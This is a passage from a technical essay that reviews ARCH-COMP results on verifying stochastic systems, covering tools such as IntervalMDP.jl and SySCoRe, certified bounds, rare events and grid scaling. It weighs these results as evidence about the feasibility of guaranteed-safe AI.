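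The vehicle took by far the longest. The tool spent 18,799 seconds building the abstraction, 89,761 seconds synthesising a controller and 3,775 seconds on the upper bound. The certified probability of reaching the target was zero because, according to Abate and colleagues, no cell lay wholly inside the target, so the tool could never confirm that the car had arrived.

The grid was much too coarse for the task. It divides each 24-unit position coordinate into six intervals of 4 units, while the parking space in the 2021 description is only 1.5 units wide. With 16 intervals per coordinate, a cell would fit the space exactly, but the grid would have about seven times as many cells, and the run would take around nine days if the time grew in proportion. Even then the bound might be uninformative, because the car would still have to reach those cells despite the noise.

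In 2021, AMYTISS was the only participating tool that could handle this vehicle. Abate and colleagues report that it solved a 32-step version in 825 seconds, but they do not give a probability. They count 3,937,500 combinations of cell and control input, which equals IntervalMDP.jl's 157,500 cells multiplied by its 25 inputs. AMYTISS therefore probably used an equally coarse grid, and the 825-second run is not evidence that anyone has certified a seven-variable vehicle.

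Results vary more for the seven-variable building, where the task is to keep the temperature in one zone within half a degree of 20 °C for six steps. IntervalMDP.jl's lower bound on the probability of success was below 10⁻¹⁰ from every starting cell and its upper bound was close to 1, so the result is uninformative. In 2021, StocHy reported a probability of at least 0.8 with an error of 0.23, which guarantees only about 0.57 if the whole error is subtracted. AMYTISS gave about 0.8 with no stated error.

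SySCoRe reached 0.973 in 71 seconds, and 0.962 and 0.954 over two longer horizons. It first replaced the seven variables with two, then divided the two-variable model into 9 million cells. The two-variable model's output stays within a distance ε of the true output, except for a probability of at most δ at each step that it deviates further. The tool allows for both ε and δ when it computes a lower bound for the full building.

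In the 2021 results for the same building, this allowance, δ, was 0.0161 and SySCoRe reported a probability of 0.9035. Subtracting 0.0161 from 1 once for each of the six steps leaves 0.9034. Almost all of the gap between the reported probability and 1 therefore seems to have come from shrinking the model, and very little from disturbances in the building.

Shrinking the model probably works well here because the specification concerns a single temperature, so the tool can drop whatever barely affects it. A specification that constrained all seven variables would leave less to drop. In the four-variable building, SySCoRe's developers also changed the task so that only one zone's temperature mattered, while IntervalMDP.jl had to keep two zones within range. That is one reason SySCoRe certified a probability of 0.973 and IntervalMDP.jl at most 0.08.

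It is also unclear whether the tools analysed the same seven-variable building. Abate and colleagues warn that implementations disagree about its dynamics, including whether the equations have a constant term or any control. Specialists were still unsure of the benchmark's equations seven years after it appeared in the first edition in 2018. A proof about a much larger world model would be of little use to people who could not establish which model it applied to.

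IMPaCT, another tool new in 2025, ran on six benchmarks with at most four variables each. The report lists its run times and memory use, but no probabilities. It took about 52 minutes on the three-variable version of the vehicle. In the new 2025 results, no tool gave an informative bound for a system with more than four variables without first reducing the model.

### How long the guarantees last

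Most of the finite horizons set for controllers are short: 5 steps for the chain, 6 for the building, 10 for anaesthesia and 32 for the vehicle. Only the heated tank has horizons of hundreds of hours, and the competition's results for it come from simulation.

Four benchmarks have an infinite horizon, which is usually a much weaker guarantee than the term suggests. In package delivery, for example, the agent must collect a package and take it to its destination without entering a region where it would lose it. The task ends on delivery, so an infinite horizon means only that there is no deadline. SySCoRe's developers simulated the finished controller for 60 steps.

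Staying safe forever is harder. If noise pushes a system out of its safe set with probability at least p > 0 from every safe state, the probability of remaining safe for n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero. Gaussian noise has this effect on any safe set of limited size, unless the controller can cancel the noise after observing it. An AI system in continuous use would usually need to stay safe indefinitely, so a guarantee for it would have to be limited to a finite horizon or assume bounded disturbances.

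The original patrol robot and the Van der Pol oscillator both have bounded noise and tasks that never end. The robot must keep visiting two rooms, and the oscillator must keep returning to a small target region. Mascot-SDS, the tool that solved both in 2021, looks for starting states from which the probability of success is exactly 1. At that time it could not compute any other probability, so it was no use to someone who could accept a small risk.

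Different time horizons may also explain some apparent contradictions between tools. For the reduced patrol robot, IntervalMDP.jl certified an average probability of at least 0.9998 for reaching the target and avoiding the obstacle. AMYTISS gave a maximum of 0.81 for the same task on an equally fine grid. The 2025 report sets an infinite horizon for this task but describes AMYTISS as a tool for specifications with a time limit. AMYTISS probably calculated the chance of arriving by a deadline the report does not state.

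### What the noise models assume

In nine of the twelve benchmarks, the noise is independent and identically distributed, meaning that every draw comes from the same distribution and doesn't depend on the other draws. The modeller also supplies the noise parameters. For the seven-variable building, for example, the tool receives the exact mean and variance of each of six disturbances.

Extended package delivery has the most complex noise distribution, a mixture of two Gaussians. The disturbance centres on (0, 0.8) with probability 0.8 and on (−0.8, −0.8) with probability 0.2. The tool is given these centres and probabilities.

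The remaining three benchmarks have other kinds of randomness. Geometric Brownian motion has continuous noise that grows with the quantity being modelled. In the heated tank, pumps and valves fail at random times, and in one version the failure rate depends on the liquid's temperature. In the sewage plant, only the duration of the rain is random.

The amount of noise can vary widely between versions of a benchmark. The 2021 version of the Van der Pol oscillator has uniform noise between −0.02 and 0.02. The version that SySCoRe solved in 2025 has Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.2, so its standard deviation is nearly 40 times as large. Two results for "the Van der Pol oscillator" may therefore describe tasks of very different difficulty.

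The oscillator also shows how much a guarantee can depend on treating disturbances as random. Abate and colleagues explain that if an adversary chose the noise from within the same limits, one constant value would keep the oscillator away from its target forever, so no starting state would be safe. When the noise is random, the oscillator succeeds with probability 1 from many starting states. People and other AI systems can respond to what a system does, so the disturbances they cause might be closer to the adversarial case.

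Adversarial disturbances are rare in the benchmarks, but the reduced patrol robot has one in addition to Gaussian noise. This disturbance can take any value between −0.5 and 0.5 and has no probability distribution. Adding it lowered the probability that AMYTISS reported from 0.81 to 0.64 on the finer grid and from 0.65 to 0.47 on the coarser one. This combination is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues propose for human behaviour.

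In *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*, Abate, Blom and colleagues describe an anaesthesia benchmark that depends on an anaesthesiologist's past actions, with uncertainty about the action applied. In the 2025 runs, the anaesthesiologist no longer has an independent role. IntervalMDP.jl's developers used a fully automated version, and PRoTECT's set all control inputs to zero. IMPaCT's developers let the tool choose both the anaesthesiologist's actions and the machine's, although they note that it could have treated either as a disturbance to guard against.

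None of the twelve benchmarks requires a tool to handle noise whose distribution is unknown. This omission matters most for small probabilities. If noise is Gaussian, the probability that a single draw exceeds the mean by more than five standard deviations is about 3 in 10 million. If the true standard deviation is 20 per cent larger than the modeller thinks, the probability of exceeding the same limit is more than 50 times as high. Some tools can do more than the benchmarks require. IntervalMDP.jl, for example, accepts certain models learned from data.

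Correlation over time is also missing. Suppose a disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 at each step and its effects add up. After 100 steps, the total has a standard deviation of 10 if the draws are independent, but 100 if the first draw repeats at every step. Modellers can represent correlation by adding the disturbance's recent history to the state, but this increases the dimension, which is already the main obstacle for grids.

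The new water distribution network has more realistic noise. Its disturbance is the water consumption of 3,700 customers in the Danish town of Bjerringbro, measured every 15 minutes for 88 days. The predicted consumption for each time of day is the average over the whole dataset, and Abate and colleagues note that actual consumption differs from it most at the peaks. They expect weekends to differ from working days but leave this out for simplicity. The resulting errors would last all weekend, so treating them as independent would understate the risk that the water tower runs low.

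### Rare events

The probabilities that matter for serious harms are small. The competition includes several events with probabilities far below one in a thousand, and most of the published figures for these events are estimates.

| Event | Result | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| A 42-million-litre sewage buffer overflows within 30 hours | At most 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ | Certified upper bound |
| The same event | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ | Estimates from four simulation methods |
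| The heated tank runs dry within 1,000 hours | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Estimates from five simulations |
| Two cars collide while changing lanes | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Estimate from simulation |
| Geometric Brownian motion reaches 1,717 within one second | 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹ (exact value 10⁻¹⁰) | Estimate from simulation |
| The same event | At most 0.20 | Upper bound from a grid |

The only tight certified bound in the table is for the sewage plant. The plant has 11 continuous variables and 35 discrete states, but only one random quantity, the duration of the rain. That duration determines everything else, so a tool only has to find which durations cause an overflow and add up their probability. Abate and colleagues add that a large part of the plant has no influence on the answer. A system of the same size with noise in every variable would be far harder to analyse.

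A software bug prevented ProbReach, the tool that produced the upper bound, from also giving a lower bound. The upper bound's conflict with hpnmg's value remains unexplained. The whole range of one of the simulation estimates, 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ with a margin of 10 per cent, also lies above the upper bound, although this could be due to chance.

Geometric Brownian motion is a useful test because a formula gives the exact answer. Plain simulation with 10,000 runs found no events once the probability fell to 10⁻⁵. The organisers therefore also used a splitting method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

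1. Choose intermediate levels so that a run at one level has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next.
2. Start 1,000 runs and keep those that reach the first level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 runs again, and continue to the next level.
4. Multiply the fractions that survived at each level.

With ten levels, the expected product is (1/10)¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰. Averaging 1,000 repetitions of the procedure gave 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 28 per cent too low. A single repetition was much less reliable, with a typical error of three times the true value, and a quarter of the repetitions returned zero. The averages were too low at all ten levels, probably because the simulation moves in small time steps and misses brief crossings between them. Errors in this direction are the dangerous ones for a safety claim because they understate the risk.

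AMYTISS, the certified alternative, gave an upper bound of 0.20 for a system with only one variable. The bound was valid but useless, because it was about two billion times the true probability. The tool's bounds improved from 0.14 at the first level to 0.008 at the third, then grew worse as the events became rarer, because it had to divide up a larger space. Abate and colleagues conclude that current abstraction-based methods cannot handle rare events efficiently.

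Simulations can also disagree because of small numerical choices. Four of the five estimates for the heated tank lie between 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, while the FIGARO workbench gave 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. This is probably because FIGARO advanced in fixed steps of 0.1 hours and did not stop at the exact moment a part failed or the controller switched. With half-hour steps, its estimate rose to 9.4 × 10⁻⁵. The confidence intervals do not include this error because they measure only the uncertainty from a limited number of runs.

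The lane-change estimates also come from a splitting method. Four of the collisions have published figures from both splitting and plain simulation. For the most likely of the four, the results were similar, at 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ from splitting and 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ from plain simulation, but plain simulation found no collisions in the other three cases. Its figure of 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ equals 79 collisions in a million runs, and no smaller round number of runs would produce it. If every case had a million runs, plain simulation should have found about eight collisions in the second most likely case, which splitting put at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. The chance of finding none would be about 1 in 2,000, so either that case had fewer runs or the splitting method overestimates the risk.

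The cases differ only in the size of the zone around each car where one can detect the other's manoeuvre. Enlarging the zone by 7 per cent, or about 35 centimetres in front of the car, cuts the estimated collision probability from 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of about 160. On average, each extra 10 centimetres divides the risk by about four. Even a certified bound for this scenario would be of little use unless the engineers knew the true detection range to within a few centimetres.

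## Whether the verified systems have grown since 2018

The competition's reports show no steady growth in the size of the systems that tools verify. For the seven-variable building benchmark, the best probabilities certified in 2019 are higher than those in the 2025 results, and the largest benchmark has had 50 variables since 2020. Tool builders have made progress on speed, the tasks they can specify and the noise they can handle, but this progress is not reflected in the number of variables.

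### Year by year

The table below draws on the yearly reports and on the list of past results that Abate and colleagues published in 2025. It gives the full size of each benchmark, although tools sometimes ran a smaller version.

| Year | Tools and frameworks | Largest benchmark with results | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | Building (7 variables) | First five benchmarks, including the building, heated tank and anaesthesia |
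| 2019 | 8 | Building (7) | Sewage plant and three other problems |
| 2020 | At least 9 | Integrator chain (50) | Integrator chain, autonomous vehicle, Van der Pol oscillator |
| 2021 | 12 | Integrator chain (50) | Patrol robot, geometric Brownian motion |
| 2022 | 7 | Building (7) | Package delivery, minimal examples |
| 2023 | 4 | Package delivery (2) | Package delivery with mixture noise |
| 2024 | No edition | | |
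| 2025 | 6 | Integrator chain (50, but run with only 2 and 3) | Water network, lane change, reduced variants |

The growth rate fitted to this table could be almost anything, depending on the years chosen. From 2018 to 2020, the largest benchmark grew from 7 variables to 50, doubling every eight and a half months. From 2021 to 2023, it shrank by a factor of 25. The growth came from the integrator chain, a new benchmark in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2020) whose length tool builders can choose. The fall came when the organisers switched to minimal examples, so neither change is much evidence of what the tools could do.

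The list of benchmarks has barely changed since then. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* and the 2025 report give the same number of continuous variables for all twelve established benchmarks. The largest one that any tool ran at full size in 2025 was the 11-variable sewage plant. A new simulation method in hpnmg produced that result, taking 1,510 seconds on the rarest event. The simulator modes had needed 865 seconds in 2021.

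Some problems also disappeared. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2019) described three that are not among the twelve established benchmarks: a conveyor belt that must stop a workpiece under a drill despite network delays, a sequence of 16 computing tasks with random run times, and a queueing network with 231 discrete states. Of these, it has results only for the queueing network.

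The tools have changed more than the benchmarks. None of the six tools and frameworks that Abate and colleagues used in 2018 took part in 2025. SReachTools, which avoids grids and was one of the strongest tools on the building benchmark, last took part in 2021. When a tool stops taking part, its results drop out of the tables, so a later edition can look weaker even if everything verified before can still be verified.

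EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) lists no report on stochastic models among the papers in the latest proceedings. It is unclear whether the organisers held a stochastic edition without publishing a report there. Some of the developers were still active, since PRoTECT took part in the 2026 category for nonlinear systems. Another tool, StochasticBarrier.jl, took part in the category for systems with piecewise constant dynamics.

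### The building in 2019 and 2025

The building benchmark allows the longest comparison. In both years, the temperature had to stay within half a degree of 20 °C for six 15-minute steps. The four-variable version has two heated zones, and the seven-variable version restricts the temperature in only one zone.

| Variables | Year | Method or tool | Processor and memory | Time | Certified probability |
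|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2019 | StocHy | Core i7, 8 GB | 0.43 s | At least 0.99 |
| 4 | 2019 | SReachTools | Xeon, 32 GB | 21 s | At least 0.99 |
| 4 | 2019 | FAUST² | Core i7, 8 GB | 49 minutes | None |
| 4 | 2025 | IntervalMDP.jl | Core i7, 16 GB | 0.16 s | 0.08 from the best start |
| 4 | 2025 | SySCoRe | Core i5, 16 GB | 40 s | 0.973 |
| 7 | 2019 | Truncated noise | Core i5, 8 or 16 GB | 0.51 s | 0.9994 |
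| 7 | 2019 | SReachTools | Xeon, 32 GB | 8 s | At least 0.99 |
| 7 | 2025 | SySCoRe | Core i5, 16 GB | 71 s | 0.973 |
| 7 | 2025 | IntervalMDP.jl | Core i7, 16 GB | 2.2 hours | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |

The 2019 table gives FAUST² a lower bound of 0.80 but also an error of 1, which leaves no guarantee.

On these figures, the tools of 2019 did better. They even handled all seven variables without first reducing the model, which no tool managed in 2025 with an informative result. The fastest method worked as follows:

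1. Rewrite the disturbance as four independent Gaussian draws per step, and assume that each stays within 4.215 standard deviations of its mean. All four do so with probability 0.9999.
2. Forget the probabilities and allow the disturbance to take any value within those limits.
3. Compute a box that contains every state the building could then reach, one step at a time.
4. Check that the temperature stays within its limits throughout the box for six steps.

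If the check succeeds, the building can fail only when a draw exceeds the limits, so it stays safe with probability at least 0.9999⁶, or about 0.9994. The table in the 2019 report lists an error of 0.006 for this result, which is ten times the calculated value and probably a misprint. Abate and colleagues estimated that a grid of similar accuracy would need about 17 billion cells.

The method works because the noise is tiny compared with the half-degree tolerance. It treats the stochastic problem as a deterministic one by adding a margin of 0.0001 per step. With larger noise, the box would soon outgrow the safe set and the method would prove nothing. The organisers wrote in the same report that noise had little effect in most of their benchmarks. The 2019 result is real, but it's weak evidence about systems in which chance matters.

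The tasks also differ in ways that favour the 2019 results. The 0.9994 figure applies to a building that starts at its resting temperature, whereas SySCoRe designs a controller and can accept much more general specifications. In the four-variable version, StocHy had to control both zones and SySCoRe only one. IntervalMDP.jl had the same task as StocHy, but it used cells 0.2 degrees wide, more than twice the standard deviation of the noise, and chose among only four heater settings. Its poor bound is probably due more to those choices than to any limit of the method.

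A third 2025 result for the four-variable building is hard to use because it is unclear which starting states it covers. PRoTECT reported a bound of 0.999 over ten steps with no control. The printed starting region has zone temperatures of 17 to 18 °C, but the region the tool analysed runs from 18 to 21 °C, probably because of a copying error.

Hardware does not explain the differences. SySCoRe grew out of the same line of work as the truncation method, and its developers ran it in 2025 on a 2.3 GHz quad-core Core i5 with 16 GB of memory. That matches one of the two machines listed for the truncation method six years earlier. Nobody seems to have used much computing power for these benchmarks in either year.

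### Other repeated benchmarks

The anaesthesia benchmark gives the clearest sign of progress in speed. StocHy in 2019 and IntervalMDP.jl in 2025 both modelled the three-variable patient as an interval Markov decision process, without the anaesthesiologist. Both computed the probability that the patient would stay safe for ten steps. StocHy took 86 seconds and certified a probability of at least 0.994, with an error of 0.02. IntervalMDP.jl took about one second and certified 0.9998 from its best cell. The grids and machines differed, so the speedup of nearly 90 times is only a rough guide.

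With ten intervals per variable, each new variable multiplies the number of cells by ten. Even if run time grows only in proportion to the number of cells, a tool that is 90 times as fast can handle fewer than two extra variables in the same time. This is why six years of useful engineering could leave the sizes of the verified systems almost unchanged.

The hardest version of the anaesthesia problem remains unsolved in these reports. In 2019, Abate and colleagues tried to include the noise and an anaesthesiologist who may give extra doses. They considered the worst cases, such as two doses in a row when the drug level was already high. They could not find a set of starting states that guaranteed safety, and concluded that the problem needed more advanced tools. The 2025 runs did not include an independent anaesthesiologist, which matters more than the number of variables because unpredictable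 people are central to guaranteed-safe AI.

Results for the Van der Pol oscillator cannot show whether the tools have improved, because the task changed. In the version that Abate and colleagues described in 2022, an oscillator without a controller had to stay in a square 10 units wide and keep returning to a target 0.3 units wide and 0.9 high. SySCoRe's 2025 version had larger noise, a controller, a square 6 units wide and a target more than twice as wide as before, which the oscillator had to reach only once. The run took 53 minutes, and the report gives no probability. PRoTECT certified a probability of 0.80 for staying safe over five steps without a controller.

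The autonomous vehicle benchmark shrank from seven variables to three. AMYTISS ran the seven-variable version in 2021, without a published probability, and the three-variable version in 2025, with a probability of about 0.99 in 337 seconds. The smaller version also has an easier target, which covers about a quarter of the area in which the vehicle can move, whereas the original vehicle had to fit into a parking space. The 2025 result is therefore not evidence of progress on the original problem.

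### Progress that dimension does not show

In 2019, the organisers asked for specifications that went beyond staying safe or reaching a target. The package delivery problem, added in 2022, has such a specification. An agent that loses its package must fetch another, so its best move from a given position depends on whether it is carrying one. To track this, a tool combines the agent's position with an automaton that has three states: empty-handed, carrying and delivered.

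SySCoRe solved this task in 11 seconds in 2025. IMPaCT could not accept the specification directly, so its developers built one controller for delivering the package and another for going back after losing it, and switched between them. SySCoRe is still the only tool with a result for the version with mixture noise.

Tools have also become better at long horizons. FAUST²'s error grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a longer guarantee needs a finer grid. SySCoRe's error does not grow in this way, so it can give useful bounds even for tasks without a deadline. But longer tasks are still harder. In 2025, lengthening the specification for the four-variable building lowered SySCoRe's best probability from 0.973 to 0.958 and then to 0.847. For the seven-variable building, the longest specification increased the run time from 71 seconds to 13 minutes.

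For infinite horizons, IMPaCT computes a lower and an upper value for each probability and repeats the calculation until the two differ by at most one in a million. Without this check, it could stop too early, while the probability was still changing slowly.

Several tools, including AMYTISS, IMPaCT and IntervalMDP.jl, can now use graphics processors, which perform many simple calculations at once. Abate and colleagues explain that AMYTISS can also calculate transition probabilities when it needs them instead of storing them all, which saves a great deal of memory but repeats the same work at every step. The only graphics processor listed for the 2025 runs is an integrated Intel chip, so the competition has hardly tested what this hardware could do.

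Better data structures may matter as much as hardware. Two tools that entered the competition in the same year, IMPaCT and IntervalMDP.jl, both ran the reduced patrol robot in 2025 with 1,681 cells and 441 possible inputs. IMPaCT took about 23 minutes and used 8.84 GB for its tables of transition probabilities. IntervalMDP.jl was nearly 70 times faster, at 20 seconds, and needed 0.39 GB for its whole abstraction, partly because it exploits the structure of the system.

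Simulation has also improved. In 2019, a splitting method estimated the probability that the heated tank runs dry with a margin of error of 0.24 × 10⁻⁴. Plain simulation, with the same model and about the same number of runs, had a margin of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and would have needed about 34 times as many runs to match the splitting method. This helps engineers estimate how likely an accident is, but it isn't progress toward certified bounds.

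### Why the series cannot give a growth rate

Tool builders take part when a benchmark suits their tool. In 2022, AMYTISS, StocHy and FAUST², which all build certified abstractions, did not take part because most of that year's benchmarks mixed continuous and discrete behaviour in a way the tools did not directly support. Their absence was therefore unrelated to their progress. Each edition has between four and twelve tools, so one or two such decisions can change the largest result.

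The organisers' aims also changed in 2022, when they called the tools early-stage and began to collect problems that every tool could run. The systems in the competition could easily get smaller even while the field doubles the size of those it can verify, because the competition rewards comparability, not size.

Small entry lists appear to be normal in other ARCH-COMP categories. The 2026 category for linear systems without randomness was in its tenth edition, and EasyChair lists only two tools and eight benchmarks for it. The category for systems with neural-network controllers had four tools and 12 benchmarks. Both had fewer tools than the six in the stochastic category in 2025, so low participation is weak evidence about whether a method works.

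Benchmarks for systems without randomness can also be small. A suite proposed in 2026 for testing temporal specifications ranges from two-variable systems to a ten-variable vehicle drivetrain. Its description covers linear and nonlinear models and mentions no random disturbance. If researchers choose ten variables even in this suite, the small size of stochastic benchmarks must partly reflect what is convenient for a new kind of task.

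VNN-COMP, a separate competition for verifying neural networks in isolation, would not be a better measure of growth. Its tools check how a fixed network turns a range of inputs into outputs, with no random environment and no time horizon over which errors can build up. Verifying a network with millions of parameters is a different problem from verifying a system with millions of state variables, so an increase in the size of verified networks would not imply an increase in the size of verified systems.

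For these reasons, the lack of growth is only weak evidence against guaranteed-safe AI. It still counts, because advocates expect limits to recede as tools improve, and the tools improved after 2019 without any visible increase in the size of certified systems. The organisers also knew that larger problems were wanted. They wrote in 2019 that realistic industrial safety problems were typically much larger than anything the benchmarks could then include, and six years later their tables still contain no certified result at that scale.

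A better test would be easy to design. Each year, tool builders could run the integrator chain with 2, 4, 8 and more variables on the same machine and publish the certified probability and run time for each length. Part of the infrastructure already exists. The 2026 competition had an automated system that runs submitted tools on common hardware, and its organisers hope to extend it to every category.

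## Whether the cost of more dimensions can be avoided

Most of the competition's tools for designing controllers divide the state space into cells, and each added variable multiplies the number of cells. That could explain why the certified systems have stayed so small. Researchers have reduced the computation by storing each variable's behaviour separately, by replacing a system with a smaller one, and by analysing the parts of a network one at a time. Analysing parts separately has worked on networks with hundreds of parts, but all three methods require a system with a suitable structure.

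### How a grid produces a certified bound

In an interval model, such as IntervalMDP.jl builds, each cell of the grid is one state and each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, set out the rules that let the results of such a model carry over to the real system:

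1. Treat everything outside the gridded region as unsafe.
2. Count a cell as part of the target only if all of it lies inside the target, and as unsafe if any of it touches an unsafe region.
3. Working backwards from the last step, choose the control input for each cell that does best under the worst probabilities the limits allow.
4. To control the real system, find the cell that contains its present state and apply the input chosen for that cell.

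Step 3 is pessimistic value iteration. For a cell s that is neither target nor unsafe, it computes

V_k(s) = max_a min_γ Σ_t γ(t) V_{k−1}(t),

where V_k(s) is the certified probability of success with k steps left, a is the control input and t runs over the destination cells. The minimum is over every set of transition probabilities γ that respects the limits and adds up to 1.

To see how the minimum works, take the earlier example of a warm room and replace its exact probabilities with invented limits.

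| Destination | Value with one step fewer left | Limits on probability | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Warm | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Overheated | 0 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The tool first assigns each destination its lowest probability, which accounts for 0.7 of the total. It then assigns the remaining 0.3, starting with the worst destination. Overheated gets 0.2, which brings it to its limit, and warm gets the last 0.1. The certified value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64. Assigning the remainder to the best destinations first gives 0.84.

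Mathiesen and colleagues prove that the original system's probability of success under this controller lies between the lower and upper values. At each step, wherever the system is inside a cell, its true transition probabilities lie within the limits for that cell, so the worst-case probability of success cannot be higher than the true one.

The gap between 0.64 and 0.84 comes from the width of the cells. A real room is at one temperature, but at every step the calculation assumes the least favourable temperature in the cell. Narrower cells bring the limits closer together, but more of them are needed.

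### How fast the grid grows

A grid with k cells along each of n axes has kⁿ cells. At ten cells per axis, two variables give 100 cells, seven give 10 million and 50 give 10⁵⁰. A plain interval model grows even faster, because for each control input it stores two limits for every pair of cells, or 2 × k²ⁿ numbers.

Faster computers do little to offset this growth. Suppose the computing power available for verification rose fivefold every year. At ten cells per axis, each year's increase would allow log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7, more variables if the work is proportional to the number of cells, and about 0.35 if it is proportional to the square of that number. Going from seven variables to 50 would take about 62 years in the first case and 123 in the second. With only three cells per axis, the 0.7 would rise to about 1.5 variables a year, but cells that wide will often give vacuous bounds.

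For the seven-variable building, the grid that Abate and colleagues describe for IntervalMDP.jl has 10 × 15 × 8⁵ = 4,915,200 cells and eight control inputs. A plain interval model would need 2 × 4,915,200² × 8 numbers, or about 390 trillion, which would fill about 3.1 petabytes at eight bytes each. IntervalMDP.jl stored its model in 781 MB, about four million times less, and ran on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

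The bound was still vacuous, so memory and tightness are separate obstacles. Halving the width of every cell should tighten the bound, but it would also multiply the number of cells by 2⁷, or 128. The 2.2-hour run would then take about 12 days if time grew in proportion to the number of cells, and about four years if it grew with the square of that number. Halving the width once might also not be enough.

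### Storing each variable separately

IntervalMDP.jl saved the memory by using what Mathiesen and colleagues call an orthogonally decoupled model. If the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of the probabilities that each variable lands in its own interval. With n variables divided into k intervals each, the tool therefore needs limits for only n × k intervals instead of kⁿ cells, for each starting cell and input. For seven variables with ten intervals each, that is 70 pairs of limits instead of 10 million.

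| Variables | Cells at ten per axis | Memory for a plain model, one input | Memory for a decoupled model, one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 160 KB | 32 KB |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.6 GB | 6.4 MB |
| 7 | 10 million | 1.6 petabytes | 11 GB |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1.6 billion terabytes | 16 TB |

The decoupled model still has one entry for every starting cell, so each new variable multiplies its size by a little more than ten instead of by 100. By the same formula, the building model would need more than 40 GB, but it took only 781 MB. The tool must therefore have used further structure, perhaps by leaving out transitions that cannot happen.

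Mathiesen and colleagues tested the method on ten problems. The four with the most variables were these:

| System | Variables | Cells | Memory | Time | Average lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, ten steps | 4 | 1,225 | 3 MB | 0.3 s | 0.263 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 192,000 | 611 MB | 13 minutes | 0.004 |
| Linear test system | 6 | 262,144 | 237 MB | 6 minutes | 0.958 |
| Linear test system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 2.3 GB | 3.9 hours | 0.952 |

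For the seven-variable test system, a plain model would have needed about 70 TB, and neither rival interval method finished. The result is much better than those for the competition's seven-variable building and vehicle, but the test system is also much easier. Without noise, each variable's next value would be 0.7 times its current value minus 0.1 times that of one other variable, and the system could never leave the box in which it has to stay. The system also has no control input.

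The noise was probably smaller than the paper states. With the printed variance of 0.1, each variable would have a probability of at least 0.0016 of leaving the box at every step. The probability that seven variables all stay inside for ten steps would then be at most about 0.90, below the certified average of 0.952. The figures are consistent if 0.1 was the standard deviation.

A system with few dimensions can still be hard to verify. The cart has only four variables, but its equations come from a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the tool certified almost nothing. The average gap between the tool's bounds was 0.76. Coarse cells are probably part of the reason, since each interval for the cart's speed was 3.4 units wide, on a track only 4 units long. A learned world model for guaranteed-safe AI would resemble the cart more than the linear test system.

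Decoupling reduces run time much less than it reduces memory use. In theory, it speeds up each backward step only by a factor equal to the number of variables, because the calculation still combines every starting cell with every destination. Going from six variables to seven raised the time for the backward recursion from 6 minutes to 3.9 hours, a factor of 39. At that rate, eight variables would take about six days on the same machine, and ten would take about 25 years.

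It does tighten the bounds, however. Suppose two variables can each be low or high, with a probability of being high between 0.4 and 0.6, and failure occurs if both are high or both are low. A plain model built by multiplying the limits gives each of the four combinations a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. It therefore allows a failure probability of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, or 0.68 once the four probabilities are required to add up to 1. With independent noise, the highest possible failure probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The plain model's bound is higher because it allows the two variables to be correlated, which independent noise rules out.

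The decoupled method gets 0.60 in this example, which is better than 0.68 but not exact. It handles the variables one at a time and lets the worst case for the second depend on where the first landed. Mathiesen and colleagues say that finding a solution that is both exact and efficient is still an open problem. On the four-variable building, decoupling raised the average lower bound from 0.090 to 0.263, which left most of the gap.

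*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) reduces the same looseness by also limiting the probability of landing in groups of cells. The system may always miss cell A from one part of the starting cell and always miss cell B from another, so the lower limit for each is zero. But if it has at least a one-fifth chance of landing in A or B from every point in the starting cell, that becomes a lower limit for the pair. The extra limits improve the bound but don't reduce the size of the grid.

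Requiring independent noise is a real restriction. If cold weather cools all the rooms of a building at once, the noise in their temperatures is correlated and the product rule fails. Engineers can sometimes recover independence by choosing different coordinates, or by describing the noise as a mixture of simpler distributions. Mathiesen and colleagues handle mixtures by building a separate decoupled model for each component, so a distribution with many components takes more computation.

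Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, extend the approach to systems whose equations and noise are unknown. They estimate the limits from observed transitions, assuming that the noise is independent across variables and that they know how quickly each variable's next value can change with the present state. With four variables and 20 intervals each, a plain model needs 160,000 estimates for one cell and input, while a decoupled one needs 80. Having fewer estimates also permits much narrower limits from the same data, because each estimate can be given a larger chance of error. If the total chance of any error is capped at 1 per cent, each of the 160,000 estimates is allowed a chance of about 6 in 100 million, and each of the 80 about 1 in 8,000.

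In their tests, this raised certified probabilities by up to 25 percentage points and cut memory use by a factor of up to 23. The largest system was a robot with four variables, so working without a given model meant going back to smaller systems. This matters for guaranteed-safe AI because its developers would also have to learn much of their world model from data.

### Replacing the system with a smaller one

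Model reduction lowers the exponent itself by replacing a large model with a smaller one. Engineers have long done this, but the usual guarantees don't establish how likely the two models' outputs are to drift apart, which a verifier needs to know. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, describes methods for networks that instead show the two models have similar transfer functions, meaning that they respond alike to oscillating inputs.

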